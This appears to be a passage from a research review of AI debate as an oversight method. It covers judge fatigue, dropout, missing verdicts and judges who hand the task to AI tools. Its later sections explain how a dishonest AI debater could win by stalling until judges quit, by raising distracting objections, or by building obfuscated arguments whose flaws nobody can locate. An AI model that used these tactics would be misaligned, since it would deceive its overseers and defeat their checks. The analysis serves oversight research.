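| Under 1 minute | 901 | 98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time share similar energy levels and so interpret borderline cases alike. A simpler possibility is that the labellers discussed the tweets. Three people who labelled the same tweet within a minute on 901 occasions may well have been sitting together, and the software hid their labels from one another but could not stop them from talking. If they did talk, that inflated the early agreement, and the later scores are closer to what independent judgment would produce.

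It is also unclear whether the labelling itself tired anyone. At nine seconds per tweet, a batch of 500 takes 75 minutes, and the last batch was spread over a month. Exams or waning interest seem at least as likely a cause as fatigue. The tweets may also have become harder to label. Tweet length and ambiguity about the language made little difference to agreement, but these are crude measures of difficulty, and neither would capture irony.

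Three people from one university cannot show how common the pattern is. They shared a calendar, so their exam period counts as a single event. If run lengths were equally likely to rise or fall, all three would rise by chance one time in eight. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite a similar decline in an earlier project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't identify the cause. The study is good evidence that labels can change a lot during a project, but it gives little evidence about how much of the change comes from tiredness.

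### Tests with preference labels

In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) gives hourly rates of decline in labelling quality, but they are not reliable enough to use. Du compared a simple choice between two responses, a five-point scale, and sliders on which labellers could express support, opposition and uncertainty. The reported declines in quality were 0.08 per hour with the simple choice, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

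Each format had only five labellers, so one or two who tire unusually slowly could explain the difference. Du does not define the quality measure behind these rates or report session lengths, item order or margins of error. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 per hour would add up to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which would leave most labellers doing little better than guessing. The sliders may still be less tiring, but a larger experiment is needed to establish that.

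Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, used a better design. They analysed ratings from 94 people, who each rated 20 pairs of AI responses, either as text or as audio, in a balanced random order. Average ratings did not drift over the session, but the time per pair fell. Their model implies that by the end text raters were a little over 40% faster and audio raters about a quarter faster. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people were becoming more efficient and that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

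The stable ratings do not fully support this conclusion. A rater who stopped reading and moved the slider at random could still give the same average rating. Agreement between raters at each position in the session would be more informative. The only attention check came at the beginning, so it could not catch raters who stopped paying attention later. At the average times reported, a session lasted about 26 minutes for text and 45 for audio, and most paid labelling shifts are presumably longer.

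Broukhim and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how time spent labelling affects preference judgments. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned preference labellers to shorter or longer sessions, which would be the most direct way to measure fatigue.

### Practice and longer periods of work

Practice can hide or outweigh fatigue, as it may have done among Parrish and colleagues' workers, whose accuracy rose by four points. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied nine million image annotations from Mechanical Turk, focusing on workers who completed at least 100 tasks. From the start to the end of a worker's time on a task, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking them. The time per check fell from 4.5 to 3.4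 seconds.

This is strong evidence against a large, lasting decline, at least in simple tasks. It is weaker evidence about a single long session, because workers could take a break whenever they felt tired. Workers who disliked the task or did it badly could also leave. Judging whether an image shows zebras with stripes also takes much less concentration than comparing two long answers.

Breast cancer screening is closer to difficult oversight work, since experts spend long periods looking for rare but serious problems. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from more than a million women, read by 360 experts. As experts read 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66%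 to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. Cancer detection did not change significantly.

The estimate for detection is less reassuring when extrapolated to a session of 200 cases, where the odds of detecting a cancer fall by about 8%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detected cancers fell by about 5% over 100 cases, though the experts may have saved certain cases for later.

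These experts are also a real example of a shared shift, because as a group they became less willing to recall women as a session went on. This was mostly beneficial in screening. A judge who became less willing to report flaws in an AI system's work might do more harm, if those flaws were common or missing them had serious consequences.

### Separating fatigue from learning and harder items

If judgments get worse over a session, the cause could be tiredness or harder items near the end, and learning could offset either effect. A suitable experimental design would help to separate the three.

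| What researchers do | If people tire | If people learn | If later items are harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the same items early and late | Worse answers late | Better answers late | No difference |
| Give each person a different random order | Decline remains | Improvement remains | Decline disappears |
| Schedule breaks at random times | Some recovery after a break | Improvement lasts | No effect |

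Researchers who repeat items to measure fatigue need a baseline, because people often contradict themselves even when rested. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Detecting a drop from 68% to 60% among tired labellers would take around 560 repeats in each condition. If an item is repeated too soon, the labeller may remember their first answer. Researchers also need some items with known answers, because a changed label doesn't show which of the two answers was right.

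*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) combined hidden repeats with random order in a study of contrasting phrases in research papers. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. The second annotator's use of the label "annoying" jumped between two batches labelled on different days but stayed steady within each batch. Fatigue that built up during a session would more likely have caused a gradual change within each batch.

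*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial that supplied Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' data, had two readers take the same cases in opposite orders for half of its batches. Recall rates and reading times fell over the session for both readers, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the pattern.

Recall rates started at about 5% when the analysis counted from the beginning of the working day, and at about 4.7% when it also included sessions that began after breaks of 20 minutes or more. A lasting gain in skill would not partly disappear over a short break, so some of the change must have been temporary. But the experts chose when to take breaks, and may have done so when they felt tired or had just finished difficult cases.

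Researchers could randomly assign preference labellers to sessions of 30, 60 or 120 minutes, with shuffled items and breaks at preset times. They would need to include everyone who started in the analysis, because the people still working after two hours may be those who tire least.

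## What is lost when judges abandon cases or leave

Researchers can include everyone who started only if they know who those people were, and many experiments report only finished verdicts, which come from the cases and judges that remained. Accuracy on these verdicts can differ a lot from what a method would achieve if judges finished every case. The main debate papers report little about unfinished cases, and in one of them a single missing verdict could determine whether the main result is statistically significant.

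### Three ways to lose a judgment

A judge may abandon one case and carry on with others, leave the pool altogether, or stay but stop judging, for example by clicking through the remaining cases or pasting each question into an AI tool.

| What happens | What the records show | Other possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A judge abandons a case | A start time but no verdict, perhaps with a last credence | A software fault, or a case still in progress |
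| A judge leaves the pool | No activity after a certain date, and unopened cases | The contract ended or the work ran out |
| A judge stays but stops judging | A full set of verdicts, perhaps with very short times, repeated answers or failed attention checks | Practice, or a run of easy cases |

Researchers can count abandoned cases and departed judges if the software saves a record when each case begins. A judge who keeps submitting answers without judging the cases leaves no missing records to count. Random clicking lowers accuracy, so researchers may notice it, but an AI tool could raise accuracy and also pass the attention checks. Parrish and colleagues built some of their checks by pairing the wrong answer with an argument or excerpts from a different question, and a current language model would easily notice the mismatch.

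An AI tool could also defeat the purpose of the QuALITY debates, where the judge must not see the story. Michael and colleagues note that the stories are in the public domain and probably appear in GPT-4's training data. A tool with web access could look them up. A correct verdict would then count as a success for debate, even if nobody had read the debate.

### When missing verdicts distort the results

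The results are biased when judges' leaving is related to whether their verdicts would have been right. If judges left at random, the results would only be less precise.

The most obvious link between abandoned cases and measured accuracy is difficulty. Suppose judges are right in 90% of 60 easy cases and 60% of 40 hard ones, or 78% overall. If they abandon half of the hard cases, accuracy among the finished cases rises to 82.5%, although nobody has judged any better. If this happens only in debate, perhaps because there is more to read, debate will appear 4.5 percentage points more accurate than consultancy even when the two are equally good.

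The ability of the judges who leave also affects the pool's average accuracy. If ten judges are right 90% of the time and ten are right 60% of the time, the pool averages 75%. When five of the weaker judges leave, the average rises to 80%. Such differences in ability are realistic. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the top half of judges were each right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% for all judges together.

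Departures can also make it look as if people improve with practice. They probably don't explain the four-point gain among Parrish and colleagues' online workers, because that analysis covered only people who completed at least 50 tasks in a condition. But that restriction excluded anyone who quit sooner, and those people may have been the most prone to fatigue.

Losing judges before they learn which protocol they will use mainly limits whom the results apply to, but losing them afterwards can undermine the comparison between protocols (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023, *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*). Parrish and colleagues kept the better half of their pilot judges, so their results apply to good judges. Carro and colleagues excluded people who finished too quickly, which is riskier. Reading speed depends partly on the protocol, so the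 same cut-off could remove different kinds of people from debate and consultancy.

### A debate advantage that may not exist

Suppose an experiment randomly assigns 100 cases to debate and 100 to consultancy. Judges finish 80 debates and get 68 right (85%). They finish 95 consultancies and get 72 right (76%). Debate appears to be nine percentage points more accurate.

The safest way to allow for the missing verdicts is to count them all as wrong, then all as right. Accuracy then ranges from 68% to 88% for debate and from 72% to 77% for consultancy. Debate could be from 9 points worse to 16 points better, so the experiment has not established an advantage for debate.

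Extra assumptions narrow the ranges:

| Assumption about the unfinished cases | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68–88% | 72–77% | −9 to +16 |
| Judges would have been right at least half the time | 78–88% | 74.5–77% | +1 to +13.5 |
| The same, but no more often than in finished cases | 78–85% | 74.5–76% | +2 to +10.5 |

The result therefore depends on whether judges would have done at least as well as guessing in the debates they abandoned. Judges can do worse than guessing, as hurried readers did on the hard QuALITY questions. If consultancy's five missing cases resembled its finished ones, debate would need about eight correct verdicts among its 20 missing cases to match consultancy.

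Researchers can instead assume that anyone who would finish a debate would also finish the consultancy. Then 80 of the 95 finished consultancies are comparable with the 80 finished debates, though nobody knows which 80. If the other 15 verdicts were all wrong, consultancy's accuracy on the comparable cases would be 72 out of 80, or 90%. If they were all right, it would be 57 out of 80, or 71%. Debate's accuracy was 85%, so it could be anywhere from five points lower than consultancy's to 14 points higher. This range is narrower but still includes zero, and it covers only cases that judges would finish under both protocols.

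Weighting instead assumes that abandoned cases resemble finished ones of the same recorded difficulty. Suppose half of the debates were on easy questions and half on hard ones. Judges got 45 of the 48 easy questions they finished right, and 23 of the 32 hard ones. Giving easy and hard questions equal weight lowers the estimate of debate's accuracy from 85% to 83%. This correction will be too small if judges abandoned the hardest of the hard questions.

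Collecting new data is better than relying on any of these assumptions. Researchers could choose ten of the 20 abandoned debates at random and pay the judges extra to return and finish them. If the judges got six right, the best estimate would be 12 of the 20 correct, which would put debate's overall accuracy at 80%, though ten cases are too few for a precise estimate.

None of these ranges includes ordinary sampling error. Even with no missing cases, samples of 80 and 95 would show a gap of nine points or more between two equally accurate methods about one time in eight.

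### Selective dropout in online experiments

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that 30% to 50% of online participants quit before the end of some standard psychology experiments. Dropout rates also differed between conditions, which the researchers showed could produce absurd results. In one experiment, recalling a few happy events seemed to take much more effort than recalling many. Presumably, people who struggled to think of many events had quit, leaving those who found it easy. Judges who struggle with a long debate could disappear from the results in the same way.

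In another experiment, imagining putting on eyeliner appeared to make people lose weight, probably because more men than women quit the eyeliner condition and the people who remained were lighter on average.

Dropout is more worrying when it produces a result that nobody would question. In one example, people who explained their view on gun rights appeared to become less supportive of them. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* reports that nobody dropped out of the control group, which had nothing to write, while 36% dropped out of the group that had to justify their position. Most of those who quit opposed gun control. If a group of 100 began evenly split and 30 of the 36 who left were opponents, the share opposing gun control would fall from 50% to 31% without anyone changing their mind.

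A finding that debate improves accuracy is easy to believe, so researchers might not check whether dropout caused it. Debate and consultancy can also require different amounts of reading and writing, and in the gun-rights experiment people left the condition that required more work.

In *Data Replicada #6*, Joe and Leif (2020) also encountered uneven dropout on Mechanical Turk when they tried to replicate a study of how scarcity affects judgments of price and quality. Reporting of dropout has been poor too. Lo and colleagues examined all 131 experimental articles published between 2014 and 2021 in one political science journal, where they expected unusually careful reporting. They found that 60% never mentioned attrition. Another 33 articles acknowledged it, but only three of these clearly analysed and accounted for it.

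Zhou and Fishbach cut dropout by about half by giving people two short instructions, including one about how important it was not to quit partway through. That may be worth trying with judges, but someone who stays out of a sense of obligation may click through the remaining cases without considering them, leaving verdicts that look genuine where there would otherwise have been visible gaps.

### Judges who use AI tools

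*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) measured how often survey participants hand the task over to AI. It ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform designed for academic research, and admitted only people in the United States with approval rates above 98%. Its detection methods flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk as using language models.

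The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of the responses may have been coordinated rather than independent.

The 8% figure for Prolific may understate how many participants use language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions, and a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used them to produce text. These figures do not necessarily conflict with the 8%, which counts only participants caught using a model in one short survey.

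All of these figures come from surveys or writing tasks, and how often paid judges use AI tools for their verdicts is unknown. Judges may have less reason to use AI when they only choose between two answers, but reading a long debate is also tedious, and a single click leaves no text to check for signs of AI use.

Parrish and colleagues ran their Mechanical Turk experiment before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so chatbots are unlikely to have affected it. Judges needed an approval rate of at least 98%, 5,000 completed tasks and a score of at least 90% on a reading test. Anyone repeating the experiment on Mechanical Turk today could no longer assume that people who met these requirements were doing the judging themselves.

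Researchers can examine the written explanations that Khan and colleagues collected. The explanations were also used to screen judges, but a judge could have used an AI tool to pass. Hourly pay gave the judges less reason to cheat. The researchers mention no check for AI use when they describe how they chose and trained the judges.

### What the debate studies disclose

The main human experiments differ in what they disclose:

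| Experiment | Unfinished cases | Judges removed by the researchers | Other changes in who took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Counted as wrong; number not reported | About 12 of 194 | 55 people qualified but never took part |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Not reported | 16 of 32 after the pilot | Main test appears to include only 13 of the 16 judges |
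| Michael and colleagues | Not reported | None mentioned | People joined and left over six months |
| Khan and colleagues | 34 fewer verdicts than expected; no explanation | 9 of 30 before the main experiment | None mentioned |

In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, the task submitted itself when time ran out, and the researchers marked a missing answer as wrong. This keeps every timed-out case in the results and counts it against the condition in which it occurred. Without the number of timeouts, though, readers cannot tell how many errors were wrong choices and how many were missing answers.

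Changes in the pool of judges also weaken the pilot that compared time limits. All judges had 60 seconds in the first round, the second round used limits of 60 and 90 seconds, and the third used 90 and 120. Only 42 of the 55 judges completed tasks in all three rounds, so the comparison between 60 and 120 seconds partly compares different groups of people. The comparison between 90 and 120 seconds is more reliable because the third round used both limits.

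For the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues moved from Mechanical Turk to the freelancing platform Upwork, partly so that judges would finish whole batches of tasks. This suggests that incomplete batches had been a concern, but they give no completion rate for either platform. The form of their main statistical test implies that it included 13 of the 16 judges, and they do not explain what happened to the other three.

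Michael and colleagues describe how their participants changed between February and August 2023, but their results and robustness checks don't include the number of unfinished debates or consultancies. One table lists 154 human debates and another lists 155, with no explanation for the difference.

Even a few unfinished cases are worth reporting, because a single one could change whether a result is statistically significant. Judges were right in 130 of 154 human debates and 71 of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Adding one unfinished debate and counting it as wrong would raise the *p*-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of debate's advantage would hardly change, and it would take about 22 such debates to eliminate it.

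Khan and colleagues' result is much less sensitive to missing verdicts. If each of their 21 judges had answered all 47 questions, there would have been 987 verdicts, but the researchers report 953. Even if all 34 missing verdicts were in debates and would have been wrong, debate's accuracy would fall from 88% to about 82%, still above the 78% for consultancy.

The shortfall was larger in the seven preliminary rounds, where the researchers collected 2,362 of the 3,024 verdicts expected if the same 21 judges had participated fully. In one round, judges had to wait for the models to reply, and they delivered 72% of the expected verdicts, compared with 95% in the previous round, which used finished transcripts. Waiting may have driven judges away, but the researchers may also have closed the round early to start the main experiment.

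### What a study should record

The software should create a record as soon as a judge opens a case. For each case, researchers would then need:

- the protocol, the question and an identifier for the judge
- the time of each round and the time the judge left
- the judge's credence at the start and after every round
- the reason for leaving, chosen from a short list such as tiredness, difficulty, lack of time or a technical fault
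- any later decision to exclude the judge or the case, and the rule behind it

Lo and colleagues recommend plotting when participants leave, separately for each condition. In a debate experiment, the plot would show whether judges left steadily or many left at the same point, such as when the second round of speeches appeared. Steady losses would point to tiredness or boredom, while a sudden loss would suggest a problem with that part of the protocol.

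Researchers should report results both for finished cases only (by completion) and for every case a judge started (by intention to judge). The second method counts each case under the protocol originally assigned to it, like intention-to-treat analyses in medical trials. In the earlier example, 100 debates produced 68 correct verdicts, 12 wrong ones and 20 missing ones, while 100 consultancies produced 72 correct, 23 wrong and 5 missing. A developer who can send unfinished cases to someone else might prefer debate because it led to fewer wrong verdicts, but one who needs an answer every time might prefer consultancy because it led to more correct ones.

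Researchers should decide how to count missing verdicts before the experiment begins, because the rule can change the conclusion. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, the stricter rewards had a significant effect on accuracy only when the researchers counted abstentions as wrong. The reasons for an abandoned case are usually less clear than those for an abstention, which is a deliberate choice. In training, the rule would also affect whether a debater gains from wearing the judge out.

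A judge's last recorded credence can serve as a provisional verdict. If the judges in 13 of the 20 abandoned debates were leaning towards the right answer when they left, debate's accuracy would be 81%. But a judge who is about to quit may not bother to update their credence, so researchers should report this result in addition to the full range.

Judges paid only for finished cases have a reason to click through a case they would otherwise abandon, which would make the records less accurate. Paying for time removes that reason but could encourage judges to open cases and do little work. Researchers could limit the damage from abandoned cases by sending them to new judges. At ten minutes each and $35 an hour, judging all 20 abandoned debates in the example again would cost about $117. The new verdicts would show whether the abandoned cases were unusually hard, but not what the original judges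 would have decided.

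## Why a debater may prefer arguments that take long to check

Unfinished cases make a method hard to measure and can also change how debaters argue. A dishonest debater loses if the judge finds the flaw in its argument, so it benefits if the judge quits first. Training debaters on the resulting verdicts may therefore reward arguments that take a long time to check.

### A judge who might quit

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much delay could help a dishonest debater. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of quitting in each minute, and the flaw in a dishonest argument takes *c* minutes to find. A judge who finds the flaw always rules for the honest debater. A judge who quits before finding it rules on their impression so far and sides with the dishonest debater 60% of the time.

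The judge lasts *c* minutes with probability 0.95^*c*, which is 90% for two minutes, 60% for ten and 21% for thirty. The dishonest debater wins with probability

0.6 × (1 − 0.95^*c*)

or about 6%, 24% and 47% of cases.

A debater may also do better with a slow argument than with a more persuasive one that is quicker to check. If a flaw takes 30 minutes to find, the dishonest debater needs to persuade only 31% of the judges who quit to do as well as they would by persuading 60% of those who quit when the flaw takes ten minutes to find.

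In the original proposal, debaters choose which answer to defend. If two debaters who both give the right answer each win half the time, a debater benefits from lying only if the lie wins more than half the time. In this model, that happens once the flaw in the lie takes about 35 minutes to find.

If judges are more patient, with a 1% chance of quitting per minute, an argument whose flaw takes 30 minutes to find wins 16% of cases instead of 47%. But a debater who could make the flaw take 150 minutes to find would win 47% again, so the benefit lasts only if making flaws slower to find is harder than finding more patient judges.

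Real judges would not quit at a constant rate. A long, dull argument might drive them away faster, which would make delay more valuable. It might also make them suspicious, so that fewer than 60% of those who quit side with the dishonest debater.

### Three rules for unfinished cases

When a judge quits, they can still rule on their current impression, the developer can discard the case, or the rules can count any unchecked claim as false. The table gives the dishonest debater's average score under each rule, where a win scores 1, a discarded case 0 and a loss −1. The last column shows what happens to true claims that take equally long to check.

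| Minutes to check | Rule on impression | Discard the case | Count unchecked claims as false | True claims accepted if unchecked claims count as false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.88 | −0.90 | −1 | 90% |
| 10 | −0.52 | −0.60 | −1 | 60% |
| 30 | −0.06 | −0.21 | −1 | 21% |

Discarding the case prevents the dishonest debater from winning, but delay still raises the debater's average score from −0.90 to −0.21, because a discarded case is better than a loss. Leaving these cases out of the training data has much the same effect, since the debater is penalized for losing but not for stalling. The problem would also be easy to miss, because only judges who found the flaw gave a verdict, so every recorded verdict is correct even when 79% of the cases are missing.

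On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Beth Barnes, who had worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, said the team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning. A method is useless if its debates keep ending in draws. Developers could count a discarded debate as a loss for both sides, but a dishonest debater who expects to lose could then stall without further penalty, and the honest debater would be punished for the stalling.

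If judges count unchecked claims as false, debaters gain nothing from delay, but true claims with long proofs lose more often. A true claim that takes 30 minutes to check wins only 21% of the time under this rule, compared with 69% if judges rule on impression and true claims impress them as often as false ones do.

Counting unchecked claims as false is more accurate than ruling on impression when most claims in unfinished cases are false, and less accurate when most are true. If half are true, both rules get half of those cases right. If counting unchecked claims as false deters dishonest debaters from making claims that take long to check, most of the remaining claims of that kind will be true, and the rule will mainly reject true claims.

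*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a similar disadvantage for true claims. In its model, debaters take turns revealing facts, and the judge has the patience to hear only a fixed number. Suppose a claim is true only if 13 conditions all hold, each condition has a 50% chance of holding, and each debater may reveal ten facts. Even if the claim is true, the honest debater can confirm only ten conditions, so the judge gives the claim a 1 in 8 chance of being true. The dishonest debater only has to talk about something else. If the claim depended on ten conditions or fewer, the honest debater could prove it.

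### An opponent who can point to the flaw

An honest opponent can help the judge find the flaw much faster by naming the faulty step. If the judge can then confirm the fault in two minutes instead of 30, the dishonest debater's chance of winning falls from 47% to 6%, even if the judge is no more patient.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates this with Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws containing a few phrases that gave him enormous power. Legislators passed the laws without realising how much power they were giving him. Expert lawyers would need a long time to check a whole bill for such phrases, but an opponent as skilled as Moses could point them out to the judge directly.

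A dishonest debater's chances also depend on how many flaws the opponent must expose. Irving and colleagues intended a single flaw to be enough, even if the other side has given several arguments. If a dishonest debater makes ten false claims that take three minutes each to refute, it wins 47% of the time when the judge wants all ten refuted and 9% when one is enough. People may find the single-flaw rule hard to follow, because a judge who has seen a weak argument refuted may still believe a more emotionally convincing one.

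A dishonest debater can also waste time by raising objections, which Kovařík and Carey call distracting evidence. In their example, an unlikely problem could make a claim false unless an equally unlikely fix solves the problem. At first the judge has no reason to consider either. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's credence in the true answer falls to zero and stays there until the honest debater reveals the fix.

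So far, each side has used one turn, but the fix could consist of several facts. If each debater has ten turns and every objection takes five turns to answer, two objections use up all ten of the honest debater's turns. A judge who then runs out of patience relies on a surface impression that may be wrong.

Stalling doesn't work in every debate. Kovařík and Carey also analyse questions where each fact is independent evidence and adds a fixed amount to one side. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can tell when it is safe to stop. Suppose the judge favours Alice by 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. Bob's last argument was worth 1 bit and he has three turns left, so he can recover at most 3 bits, and the judge can stop without changing the outcome. With distracting evidence, the judge can't rely on this calculation, because a later fact can cancel the effect of an earlier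 one.

### Obfuscated arguments

An honest debater can point out a flaw in an argument only if they know where it is. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested debate with people and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the error. They call these obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats them as the main way debate could fail.

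An obfuscated argument has many steps that all look plausible, though a few are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says this debater "can do no better than random guessing".

A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose the debater must defend a false claim F. The debater picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

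- A is true.
- If A is true, F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. A standard test proves the number is not prime, so the honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false. But knowing which one is false would help to find the factors, and finding them is extremely hard.

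The example has a flaw as stated. One of RSA-2048's two prime factors must be smaller than its square root and the other larger, so the honest debater can always reject one of the claims, whatever X is. The dishonest debater can avoid this by claiming instead that there are no prime factors below X and none between X and the square root. Nobody knows which of these two ranges contains the smaller prime, and after 20 rounds of splitting there are about a million possible ranges.

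In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half to dispute. Here, the honest debater does not.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect the RSA example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof of the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If nobody can find a mistake, the proof is probably right. They were more concerned about ordinary physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs melt. They thought that for every physics question they were studying, a debater could build an obfuscated argument that a judge could not tell apart from an honest one.

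Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. Two of the honest arguments had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. In some of the final steps, the judge had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest debater. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 steps and errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55%. The dishonest debater can say that an honest argument this long must contain a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater can say the same about an obfuscated one.

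A rule for deciding debates that the judge hasn't finished checking can't settle this. If the judge accepts a long argument unless the opponent finds an error, debaters benefit from obfuscation. If the judge rejects it unless every step has been checked, honest debaters are penalized for long arguments. An honest debater might try to persuade the judge that the other argument is suspicious, but the suspicion may rest on experience with hundreds of similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps the judge can check.

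### Why more time is not enough

Suppose the judge thinks an argument of 1,024 steps is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false step. The judge checks 100 random steps and finds nothing wrong. This would happen every time with a sound argument and 90% of the time with a flawed one, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 53%. Even checking 512 steps without finding an error would raise it only to 67%.

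The quitting model gives a similar result. If each step takes one minute to check, a judge who goes through the steps in order and has a 5% chance of quitting per minute finds a randomly placed flaw about 2% of the time. Halving the quitting rate doubles this to 4%. The dishonest debater can undo the improvement by splitting every claim once more, which requires writing only one more pair of claims if the debate follows a single branch of the argument.

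More time does help with arguments that remain valid when a few steps are wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose the claim is false. If a debater says that two-thirds of the papers support it, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on don't, and checking ten of them at random would find one of those about 94% of the time. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, she could be wrong about only one of the 50, and ten random checks would find that paper only 20% of the time.

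The difference grows when each supporting claim rests on further claims. Li and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to find a flaw grows as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors at each level. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, ρ is 4, and with 50 out of 99 it is 50. With five levels, ρ^*d* is about a thousand in the first example and over 300 million in the second. The proof covers any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, which it can query but not inspect.

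Debate would hardly be necessary if the judge had enough time to check every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that both sides could instead write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. They conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what a checker could verify from a complete written proof of manageable length. Complexity theorists call this class of problems MA and believe it is much smaller than PSPACE.

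*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this loss matters. An AI system may use a learned shortcut to answer in one step a question that would take a person a thousand steps to check. If an answer takes the system a thousand such steps, writing it out for a person would take a million. If the opponent always knew which step was wrong, the debaters could expand only that step and write 2,000 steps in total. When the argument is obfuscated, the opponent can't tell which step is wrong, so the debaters would have to write out all million.

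Researchers have since designed rules to limit the problem. For example, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol that lets an honest debater win without using much more computation than the opponent, provided the argument is stable enough.

### Listeners who can hear or check only a few arguments

Economists studied listeners with limited time well before AI debate. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) analyse a listener who wants to know which of two positions most of the facts support, but can hear only two arguments. One of their examples is a debate about whether education has improved in the world's capitals. Suppose the capitals are Bangkok, Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. The debaters know the facts about all five and cannot lie, but each mentions only cities that support their own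 side.

Suppose only the debater arguing for improvement speaks, and the listener accepts any two favourable cities as enough evidence. The listener is then wrong in ten of the 32 possible combinations of facts, the ones with exactly two favourable cities.

The listener makes far fewer mistakes with a stricter rule. The listener divides the cities into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts two favourable cities only if they come from the same group. A debater with three favourable cities always has two in one group. If only two cities are favourable, they fall in the same group in four of the ten possible combinations, and the listener is wrong only in those four.

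Hearing both debaters can be better or worse than this, depending on the order. The best possible rule gives the equivalent of five errors if each debater names one city at the same time, but three if one speaks and the other replies. When one replies, the best rule depends on which reply answers which argument, so the listener can learn from what a debater leaves out. For instance, if someone answers a point about Bangkok with Brussels, the listener may suspect that the evidence from Manila supports the other side. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students which of the four other cities would best answer Bangkok, half chose Manila.

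A different format produces no errors. One debater lists three cities where they claim education has improved, and the other wins by proving that it has not improved in one of them. The listener needs evidence about one city at most. Like cross-examination, this works only because the opponent knows which claim to challenge.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study persuasion without an opponent in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. In their example, a job applicant describes their performance in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of the former bosses. Performance in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire applicants whose average is at least 0.5.

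An employer who ignores the applicant and always calls the first boss will make the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting the applicant choose the boss, and hiring anyone who scored at least two-thirds in that job, reduces the error rate to one-sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. The employer will still reject someone who scored 0.6 in both jobs and hire someone who scored 0.9 in one and 0.05 in the other.

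A simpler version shows why some errors are unavoidable. Suppose performance in each job is either good or bad, and the employer wants only applicants who were good in both. Consider three applicants, one who was good in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second. Under any rule, the employer's chances of making a mistake about each of them must add up to at least 100%. The other two can say whatever the applicant who was good in both jobs says. If the employer then calls the first boss, the applicant who was good only in the first job passes, and if the employer calls the second boss, the applicant who was good only in the second job passes. The employer can avoid this only by also rejecting the applicant who was good in both.

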